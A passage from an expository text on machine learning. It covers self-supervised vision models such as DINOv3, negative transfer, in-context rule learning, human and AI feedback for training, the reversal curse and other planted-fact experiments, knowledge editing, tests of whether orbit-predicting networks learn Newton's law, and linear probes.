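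Chen and colleagues measured the saving in labels directly in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020), using another way of comparing crops. A standard network trained on 1% of ImageNet's labels alone, at most 13 photographs per class, reached 25.4% accuracy. The same type of network reached 73.9% when a larger self-supervised network learned from those labels and then labelled the remaining photographs for it. With 10% of the labels, this method beat ordinary training with all of them.

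### DINOv3 and its successors

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled self-distillation to a network of 6.7 billion weights at Meta. They started from about 17 billion public Instagram images and selected 1.7 billion that covered a wide range of subjects. They added images similar to those in standard research collections, as well as the images from some of those collections, including ImageNet, without their labels. After training the network on these images, they froze it and trained new parts on top for each test.

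| Test | Trained on top of the frozen network | DINOv3 | A strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming the main object | one linear layer | 88.4% | 89.3%, pretrained on images with captions |
| iNaturalist 2021, naming species | one linear layer | 89.8% | 87.0%, same rival |
| ADE20k, outlining everything in a scene | one linear layer | 55.9 | 42.7, pretrained on images with captions |
| COCO, finding and boxing objects | a decoder with 100 million weights | 66.1 | 66.0, fine-tuned throughout |

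The ADE20k score measures how much predicted and true regions overlap, and the COCO score measures both how well a network finds objects and how accurately it places boxes around them. Both scores have a maximum of 100. On ImageNet, the best network pretrained on labelled images, with 22 billion weights, reached 89.5% under a slightly different procedure. DINOv3 came within about a percentage point of that without using any labels in pretraining. One frozen network also did well at naming, outlining and locating things, which is evidence against the idea that a network's knowledge is useful for only one task.

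However, the table doesn't show that these tasks need few labels. The ImageNet layer learned from the full labelled training set, and with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 classes it has about 4.1 million fitted values. The COCO decoder trained on COCO's 118,000 labelled images and, before that, on a larger labelled collection.

Two other tests used fewer human labels or none. In a video test called DAVIS, a person outlines the objects in the first frame, and a program carries the outlines forward by matching patches with similar features, without further training. It scored 83.3 out of 100 with DINOv3's features and 76.6 with those of DINOv2, the previous version. In the second test, a program used DINOv3's features to locate an object in each photograph without any labels. It succeeded in 66.1% of the photographs in one standard set.

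People also contributed by choosing the training data. In shorter training runs, Siméoni and colleagues found that using their selected images instead of a raw sample raised accuracy at identifying species from 70.1% to 87.0%, but accuracy on ImageNet only from 84.8% to 87.2%. Much of what the network learned about plants and animals therefore depended on which images it was trained on, and part of the selection used research collections that people had assembled.

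Smaller networks can learn much of this knowledge from the large one. Siméoni and colleagues trained student networks with the large network as a fixed teacher. *CanViT* (2026) added linear layers to these students, and one with only 21 million weights reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

The best successor depends on the task. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) changes which patches are hidden during training. A patch on the edge of a door is harder to predict from its neighbours than one in the middle of a white wall. The teacher finds the edges in each photograph, and the patches containing them are always hidden from the student, which learns to reconstruct the edges as well as the usual target. The resulting network, LingBot-Vision, has one billion weights. With frozen features on NYUv2, a test of judging distances in indoor photographs,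 it had an error of 0.296 metres, against 0.309 for DINOv3. On ADE20k it scored 53.5, which was 2.4 points below the larger DINOv3.

Fu and colleagues also used LingBot-Vision's weights as the starting point for a system that fills gaps in depth measurements. The advantage of these weights grew as they added training data for that task, though one might expect the starting point to matter less when a network has plenty of examples.

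*Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (October 2026) uses video as the training signal for its network, VANE. VANE had the lowest depth errors in the paper's own comparison, which included a DINOv3 model with 0.8 billion weights. Its error on NYUv2 was 0.329. Siméoni and colleagues reported lower errors for their largest DINOv3 network.

Results are less impressive in some specialised fields. *RootQuantV2* (Parth, 2026) reviews earlier work on agricultural images and describes the gains over ordinary ImageNet pretraining as modest but consistent. They were largest where labels were scarce.

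### When earlier training does not help, or does harm

Negative transfer happens when earlier training leaves a network worse off than a fresh start. In a mild case from Yosinski and colleagues, someone with hundreds of thousands of labelled photographs of natural things would lose about 25 points of accuracy by freezing seven layers trained on man-made things instead of training a new network. Fine-tuning usually removes this loss, but not always. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez and colleagues pretrained language models on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on computer code. This helped greatly when code was scarce, but with a lot of code, some small models did worse than models trained on code alone, perhaps because the earlier training had made their weights harder to change.

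Ben-David (2010) showed that reweighting labelled examples to match the target domain can also greatly increase the error in some cases. A hospital with mostly older patients would be using this method if its training data came mostly from younger patients and it gave the older ones in the data more weight.

A pretrained network may also be of little use on a new task until someone fine-tunes it. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) tested how well frozen networks detect abnormal kidneys in scans. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best layer of the best frozen network reached 0.605, only slightly above the 0.544 of a network with random weights. After fine-tuning, the same pretrained network reached 0.840. The frozen test averaged each layer's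 numbers over the whole image volume, which may have blurred small lesions.

Similar subject matter does not guarantee successful transfer. V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, scored 73.8% to DINOv3's 70.1% at recognising short actions in which motion matters. But it underperformed at dividing videos of operations into their stages in *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026). The two larger DINOv3 networks tested there, which had learned from still images, beat an established video network in all five rounds of testing.

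Even more training of the same kind can damage part of what a network has learned. During DINOv3's training, accuracy at naming objects kept rising, but accuracy at outlining them started to fall after about 200,000 steps. Siméoni and colleagues found that the features of patches from unrelated parts of a picture were becoming too similar. Their fix, called Gram anchoring, trains the network to keep the similarity between every pair of patches in an image close to what an earlier copy of the network produced. For example, if the earlier copy produced similar features for two patches of sky but different features for a patch of sky and a dog's ear, the network is trained to preserve that pattern, though the features themselves can change. Scores on ADE20k, which tests outlining, rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while scores on ImageNet, which tests naming, fell by 0.2 points.

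*Human-JEPA* (2026) met a related problem when it trained a general video network further on people. The network's ability to capture fine spatial detail collapsed, with no sign of this in the training itself. The fix again used an old copy of the network, this time by taking the original frozen network's outputs as training targets for fine detail. In both cases, training meant to improve a network made it lose something useful, and researchers noticed only because they tested more than one skill.

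### Telling a network a rule

McCarthy wanted to be able to tell a network that Q stands for "ch" in Chinese names, so none of these methods would have satisfied him. In a letter to Terrence Sejnowski, one of NETtalk's designers, McCarthy (1987) imagined a more elaborate network with "rules as additional inputs". A language model's prompt works in much this way. A user can write that Q stands for "ch" and X for "sh", then ask how to pronounce a list of names. Attention heads can then carry the rule to the names' positions in the prompt.

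Chinese names are a poor test today, because a language model's pretraining data will include many accounts of their pronunciation, so an invented rule or word is better. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on invented words. The prompt gave one example of the exercise, then said that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast. GPT-3 produced a sensible sentence about an excited little sister doing farduddles. This is what Marcus had said deep networks could not do with "schmister", although the researchers tried only a handful of such words.

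Google's Gemini Team ran a harder test in *Gemini 1.5* (2024), using Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They put learning materials in a model's prompt, including a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's translated examples, and very little from its explanations of grammar. The models they tested had therefore learned little by being told, which was the kind of learning McCarthy had asked about.

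So language models meet McCarthy's challenge for a short, explicit rule, but the evidence is weaker for a whole system of rules. McCarthy thought there were limits to what people could learn by being told. In the same letter, he recalled how hard it was to teach his daughters, then about 7 and 12, how voiced and unvoiced sounds correspond. Once he got them to notice the correspondence, the younger learned it almost as fast as the older.

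In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so the model no longer has the rule in a new conversation that doesn't include it. A developer can save the rule and insert it into every prompt, but the rule is then stored outside the network. Smolensky expected a reader who practiced a rule to gradually turn it into skill. Applying a rule to ten thousand names brings a language model no closer to that skill unless someone fine-tunes it on the results. Experiments with planted facts test whether a model can use a fact that has entered its weights to answer new questions.

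### The labels that remain

A model that has only learned to predict text won't reliably do what a prompt asks. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as on a page of homework. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used human labels to change this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers, called demonstrations, for some 13,000 training prompts. For about 33,000 other prompts, contractors ranked several answers from best to worst.

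Ranking makes good use of a contractor's time, because ordering four answers settles 6 pairwise comparisons and ordering nine settles 36. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to score answers in a way that fits these comparisons. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the reward model in effect predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The researchers then trained the language model on further prompts to write answers with high scores, so the contractors didn't have to read each new attempt.

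Evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights. The training used only tens of thousands of labelled prompts, compared with the hundreds of billions of words in GPT-3's pretraining. So few labels were enough because the model could already write in many styles and mostly had to learn which one people wanted.

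Developers have since replaced many of these judgements with a model's. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles and had a model criticise and revise its own answers in light of them. A model also chose the less harmful of two answers, and its choices replaced human labels for harmfulness. The researchers still used human preferences to train for helpfulness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues compared the two sources of feedback on writing summaries. Human evaluators preferred each resulting model to a baseline about 70% of the time, and liked the two equally well in a direct comparison. This is good evidence that model feedback can replace human feedback for summaries, but weaker evidence for tasks where the judging model makes the same mistakes as the model it judges.

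Training may not need a judge if a program can check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on problems such as mathematics questions with known answers and programming tasks with automatic tests. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and in the required format. Without any human demonstrations of reasoning, the model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the version intended for users, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples before this training, and later used reward models for questions without checkable answers. People had also written the problems and many of the solutions.

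No program can check a doctor's advice or a lawyer's memo so simply. For such work, developers pay experts to write tasks and grading rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer should include or avoid. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by 262 doctors. One criterion might award points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. A language model then checks an answer against each criterion, so once a doctor has written a rubric, the model can use it to grade any number of answers. HealthBench is a test, but developers can also use such rubrics as rewards in training.

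Automatic grading of professional work is close to human grading, though human graders often disagree with each other. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the completed work without knowing who or what had produced it. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

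Developers still buy human judgement. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with labelled data and expert contractors, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. A pretrained model gains almost nothing from a thousandth labelled picture of a cat, but a developer will pay a cardiologist to explain what is wrong with an answer about chest pain.

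## Experiments with planted facts and known laws

A language model that correctly answers "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" may have learned the answer from a biography or seen the same question and answer on a quiz page. The answer alone doesn't show which, and nobody knows everything in a training set that comes from the web. Deleting the question and retraining wouldn't show which either, because the set might still contain the question in French or with a spelling mistake.

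Some researchers create the training data themselves. They describe people who don't exist, or simulate planets that obey a known law. They then know what the network could have learned and in what form, so they can test whether it can answer questions that require the knowledge in another form. But artificial data are narrower and more uniform than the web, so a failure may be due to the data rather than to a general limitation of neural networks.

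### One invented biography

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. A program chose these at random, except that the employer determines the city of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, attended MIT, where she studied communications, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Her biography gives these facts in that order in six sentences, with her name only in the first.

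The researchers trained a transformer from random weights on all the biographies until it could complete them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same questions about the other half. Suppose that Anya is in the second half. The network has processed her biography hundreds of times and has learned to interpret "What is the birth city of …?" from questions and answers about 50,000 other people, so it only has to combine the two to say where she was born.

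On average, the network answered 9.7% of the questions about such people correctly. Its best result was 33%, on birth dates, which always come straight after the name. A larger network with 682 million weights, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

The researchers then wrote five versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, and repeated the experiment with the same facts, questions and type of network. Accuracy rose to 96.6%. It was 41% with rewording alone, and 70% when the same six sentences were shuffled five times.

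The order matters because, in the fixed biography, the network has already read Anya's birth date and birth city when it predicts "Meta Platforms". There are more than six million possible combinations of date and city for 100,000 people, so a combination almost always belongs to one person. The network can learn that whoever was born on that day in Princeton works for Meta Platforms, without connecting the employer with the name. This is enough to complete the biography, but it doesn't help answer a question that gives only the name. When the order varies, the sentence about the employer sometimes comes first, so the network has to predict the employer from the name alone.

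Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation by training simple classifiers, close to linear probes, to read each fact from the network's activations at different points in a biography. With one version of each person's biography, a classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, until just before the employer's name. With five shuffled versions, the classifiers could identify almost every fact as soon as the person's name had appeared.

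Lack of room doesn't explain the failure. Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each invented person's facts take at most 56 bits, not counting the name, so 100,000 people need at most 5.6 million bits. A network with 124 million weights, the size used for these biographies, has room for about 248 million bits.

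Training on the web may prevent much of the problem, because web pages describe famous people in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rewording only some people's biographies helped the network answer questions about the rest. Mixing questions into pretraining raised accuracy to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. The problem is therefore most likely with facts that a model sees in only one form, such as the contents of a company's internal manual. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small model rewrite such texts before pretraining, since fine-tuning afterwards is often too late.

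### Questions that need a further step

The network trained on five versions of Anya's biography can give her birth date. In a second *Physics of Language Models* paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) asked whether it could also use the date, for example to decide whether she was born in an even month. They fine-tuned the network on such questions about some people and again tested it on others.

They also asked the network to compare Anya with Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg, who was born in September and studied music. For one comparison, they gave each of 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. Anya's subject, communications, scored 28 and Sabrina's scored 99, so Sabrina's is luckier. The network either answered at once or first wrote down the stored facts, for example "Communications; Music".

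| Question | People in the training questions | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was Anya born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Was Anya born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was Anya born later in the year than Sabrina? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Did Anya study a luckier subject than Sabrina? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

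With enough examples, the network does learn to tell even months from odd ones, so Allen-Zhu and Li's description of these results as failures is a little strong for the months. But a learner that could recall the month and then classify it would not need tens of thousands of examples to sort only twelve months. With 100 subjects, the network barely beat guessing, and a larger network trained on 2.5 million comparisons did no better.

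The difficulty is in retrieving a fact from the weights and using it in the same step, not in the arithmetic. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in a question was even without writing down the sum. Once the network has written "October", it can read the month from the text in the next step. Similarly, a person may be able to type a PIN but have to watch their finger on the keypad to say the third digit.

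The network still needed to write facts down before answering, even after practice at doing so. When the researchers included written facts in half of the training examples and then made the network answer without writing them first, it got 55.0% of the luckiness comparisons right. Networks can also have trouble recalling part of a fact on its own. One that correctly gave a full birth date sometimes failed when asked only for the year, because in training the year had always followed the month and day.

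GPT-4 showed a similar weakness with real people. When it compared the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1950 without writing them down, it was right 71.1% of the time. This fell to 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910, although the researchers had chosen people whose birth dates it could give almost without error. They reported in May 2024 that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 still failed on such questions.

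GPT-4 corrected its mistakes when it wrote the dates down. Many models in 2026 write out their reasoning before they answer, so users should rarely notice the problem with facts that the model can recall. Someone would have to repeat the tests with written reasoning switched off to find out whether these newer models can combine stored facts without writing them down.

### The reversal curse

Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the network all of Anya's details and asked for her first name. Accuracy on such questions was close to zero, even after the network trained on reworded biographies and on the same kind of question about other people. It improved only when they changed the biographies to put some of the facts before the name.

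In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found the same failure and named it. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" doesn't learn to answer questions that give B and ask for A.

"The Reversal Curse" first describes an experiment in which GPT-3 was fine-tuned on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 wordings of each fact. For some celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, such as the composer Uriah Hawthorne, the description came first. When the question kept the training order, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was at most 0.1% for either group.

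Berglund and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned the reversed fact even weakly. After a description of Daphne Barrington's film, the model gave her name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. The result was the same for networks with 350 million and 175 billion weights. It held even though the training set presented other celebrities in both orders, which could have taught the model that such facts are reversible.

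The second experiment used real people. The researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

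This evidence is weaker than that from the first experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained the model to avoid giving out information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

People also find it harder to recite a sequence backwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no case in which people fail as completely as the models did in the first experiment. They also found that a model can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the reversal curse affects only facts that the model has to retrieve from its weights.

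#### Causes and remedies

Training to predict the next word changes a network's weights so that the name "Daphne Barrington" makes the description of her film more likely to follow. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that this change does not reward the network for getting from the film to her name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this by comparing two models. GLM, which learns partly by filling in gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

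Training on text backwards as well as forwards is a remedy that needs no new kind of network. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reversed each passage but kept names intact, so that a network could learn to predict "Daphne Barrington" after the words about her film. The resulting models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computing. The researchers also explained that a bigger training set doesn't solve the problem because a few facts appear very often on the web and most appear rarely, so many facts will always appear in only one order in the training data.

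Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data in another way but kept the left-to-right design. A model with a billion weights then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. This contradicts Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that left-to-right models cannot search in reverse unless their training text has the facts in reverse order.

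A model that answers in both directions might still store the fact separately for each. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two kinds of training that improve reversal. Both worked only because they made the network practise predicting the name as well as the description. The researchers found little evidence in the activations of a single representation for both directions. The network seemed to store the forward and reverse facts as separate entries.

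The curse therefore results from a particular kind of training and is not a limit on all networks. The 2026 remedies are evidence that ordinary training still produces it, at least in models small enough for these researchers to train. The original examples are now poor tests of larger models, because articles about the curse have put "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" on the web in that order. A fair test would need obscure or newly invented facts.

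Written reasoning helps less here than with comparisons. To find the actor whose mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, a model can list actors and recall each one's mother, but this works only if the right actor is on its list. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a neater method that GPT-4 used with the Bible. When asked for the verse before a given one, it wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number. This method doesn't work for novels, because their sentences aren't numbered. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. A web search avoids the problem by putting the fact into the prompt.

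Some fine-tuned models can state a rule that they learned only from examples, so training can still give a network knowledge in a form that its examples never had. The reversal experiments show that this doesn't happen reliably, even when the change of form is very simple.

### Changing one fact and checking the rest

Suppose Anya leaves Meta Platforms for a company in Detroit. Anyone who hears this will conclude that she no longer works in Menlo Park, but won't change their mind about her birthday. If a language model stores her job in a form that its other knowledge depends on, changing her employer in the model should have the same effects.

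Knowledge-editing methods make such changes by adjusting a few of a model's weights until it gives a new answer to a particular question. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of about 5,000 edits that checks whether related answers change as they should. The leading methods often changed the target fact without changing the answers that depend on it. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that changed the weights. This fits the reversal results, in which models could also use a fact from the prompt more flexibly than one from their weights.

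A failed edit is weaker evidence about how networks store knowledge than a failure to answer a question, because the editing method may have changed the wrong weights. Anya's employer might be stored in several places, and an edit that reaches only one would leave the others in conflict with it. The test also covers only a small share of the possible consequences, and none more than two steps from the edited fact.

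Edits can also change answers that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to correlations between representations. A model may represent two facts similarly even though people see no connection between them, so editing one affects the other.

Researchers were still trying to control both kinds of effect in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) appeared. Swapping one concept for another in a model's activations can change many dependent answers at once, so the difficulty may come partly from editing weights one fact at a time.

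### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A planet's path is a better test of general knowledge than a birthday, because one law produces every path. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems. The force between two bodies is

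F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. The team simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it had never seen. When predicting one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

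#### The inductive bias probe

When a few examples fit many different rules, a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some rules and not others. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should favour rules that depend on masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues tested for this as follows:

1. They listed the quantities that determine what happens next under the law, which together make up the state. For orbits, these are the masses and the relative positions and velocities.
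2. They invented 100 small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state. Each task had 100 examples, and each answer was a weighted sum of the quantities in the state.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on each task.
4. They gave all 100 copies the same new orbits and recorded their answers.
5. They compared the answers for pairs of orbits. If the network relies on the state, two orbits in nearly the same state should get nearly the same answer from every copy, and orbits in very different states should often get different answers.
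6. They did the same with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as its input, to see what a learner that relies on the state would do.

In a simpler case, a counter starts on the first square of a row and moves left or right. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it on the second square. If each task gives every square a random label, the two sequences always have the same label within a task. A network that keeps giving them different labels is responding to something other than the counter's position.

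The orbit network did poorly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas. On five random samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Three of the five left out distance. When they applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

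This doesn't necessarily mean that the network had learned five laws, since a formula search returns a formula even when predictions follow no simple rule. The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. The oracle received the masses directly, but the network couldn't infer a light planet's mass from its orbit, because that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a heavy sun. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also ran a version with two bodies of similar mass, whose motions do reveal their masses. The search still found an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁ / eʳ.

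#### The same test on a board game

In the board game Othello, the state is the position of the pieces. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 out of 1 on the probe's measure of whether it treated identical boards alike, no better than an untrained network's 0.71. It tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. Predicting a legal move doesn't require telling such boards apart, so training did little to make the network distinguish them.

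The same experiments also showed that the transformer had learned something reusable about Othello, even though it failed to treat identical boards alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the transformer that had already learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It also did better on two other new questions about the board.

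#### What the network could see

The best reply to the orbit experiment comes from Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), who argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network failed because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. The network therefore started training with no information that bin 3,000 was closer to bin 3,001 than to bin 6,000. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned only a rough map of space, which left it little chance of discovering a law that depends on distance.

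The researchers gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits better, but when given a long record of earlier positions, they used Kepler's approach of fitting an ellipse and continuing along it. When the researchers limited the network to the most recent positions, its internal states came to represent Newtonian forces.

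The length of the record matters because of how forces act. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

If a planet moves from 10.0 to 11.0 along one axis in one time step and no force acts on it, it will be at 12.0 after the next step. If it reaches only 11.9, a force has pulled it back by 0.1. To predict the next position, a network that receives only the last two positions has to compute something like the force. A network that receives a long record of positions can extend the planet's past path instead.

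This shows that transformers can learn something close to Newton's law from orbits. But Liu and colleagues chose the short record because they already knew that the motion depends only on the recent past. A researcher studying an unknown law might not know which restriction to impose. The inductive bias probe also tests whether a model applies one law to every new task, which is harder than representing forces while predicting orbits.

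Newton's law appears many times in the training text of large language models, so Vafa and colleagues also gave a small test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test used only five solar systems and one kind of prompt, so it is slight evidence even about those models, and newer ones may do better. It suggests that a model can fail to apply a law from its training text when the prompt doesn't mention that law.

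### Two networks that draw the same skull

Liu's networks could predict an orbit by continuing a curve or by working out a force. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks with almost identical outputs but very different internal workings. Each network took a point's position as input and gave the colour at that point, so running it on every point produced a picture of a skull.

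One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking a favourite from several variations. The program then made slightly altered copies of the network that had drawn the favourite. Nobody had set out to draw the skull that this process produced. The researchers trained the other network in the usual way, by adjusting its weights until its output matched the same picture.

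The researchers then mapped how strongly each hidden unit responded at every point. In the Picbreeder network, the maps had simple, regular shapes, many of them symmetrical like the face, while the other network's maps were mostly irregular patches. They also changed single weights. In the Picbreeder network, some of these changes opened the mouth or closed an eye without changing the rest of the skull. In the other network, the changes tended to distort several parts at once.

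Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce such representations and that a low error rate hides this. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly argues that two networks can give the same outputs on every ordinary input and still behave differently when someone changes their internal states.

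If the hypothesis is right, it would help explain why a network can store a fact but be unable to use it elsewhere. For example, a network that draws the two halves of a face separately would have to learn twice that eyes can close. Coda-Forno and colleagues found forward and reverse facts in separate entries, which looks like a fracture of this kind, though they were not testing the hypothesis.

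The skull experiment is narrow. The trained network learned only one picture, so it gained nothing from representing symmetry in a reusable way, whereas a model that learns from millions of pictures might gain a lot. People also shaped the Picbreeder network through many choices, and they may have kept pictures that varied in pleasing ways. The researchers then picked that network from a large collection. The comparison therefore doesn't show how fractured a large language model is in 2026.

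Cammarata argued in 2026 that the representations in neural networks may be easier to understand than people had thought. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) replies that a readable representation may still be a bad one, and that most research on the insides of networks describes representations without judging them. The paper proposes adding a second training goal that rewards regular patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks, on the hypothesis that such regularity is essential to a good representation. A pattern that looks tidy to a person may not be easier for a network to build on, so the test of the method is whether the resulting networks learn new tasks with less training.

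## Reading knowledge from activations, and checking that the network uses it

Nobody can draw a map of a hidden unit in a language model the way Kumar and colleagues could for each hidden unit in their skull networks. To find out whether a language model's activations encode a property, such as whether a word is a noun, researchers usually train a second, much smaller model to predict that property from the activations.

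### The linear probe

A linear probe takes the vector h that a network computes for one word, and gives a probability for each possible label:

probabilities = softmax(Ah + b).

A is a grid of weights with one row for each label, and b holds the biases. Like the birdwatcher's output layer, the probe learns these numbers from labelled examples while the network beneath it stays frozen. Each label's score is its weighted sum of the activations plus its bias. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of all the results.

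Suppose h has only two numbers. The row for "noun" is (2, −1), the row for "verb" is (−1, 2), and both biases are zero.

| Activation | Noun score | Verb score | Probability of "noun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 | −1 | 99.8% |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 3 | 4.7% |

This probe divides the plane along a straight line, with nouns on one side and verbs on the other. It would fail if nouns lay at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and verbs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because no straight line separates the two groups. A nonlinear probe, which has a hidden layer, could separate them. Researchers still often prefer linear probes because a transformer's layers also start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so a later layer could easily read anything that a linear probe can.

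### Did the probe learn the task itself?

An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network has learned parts of speech. The activation for "dog" differs from the activation for "eat", so a flexible probe with enough examples could memorise that the first is a noun and the second a verb, in which case the knowledge would be in the probe rather than the network.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this danger. They used a standard collection of English sentences in which each word carries one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always have tag 17. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random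 ones.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language network that was widely used at the time.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
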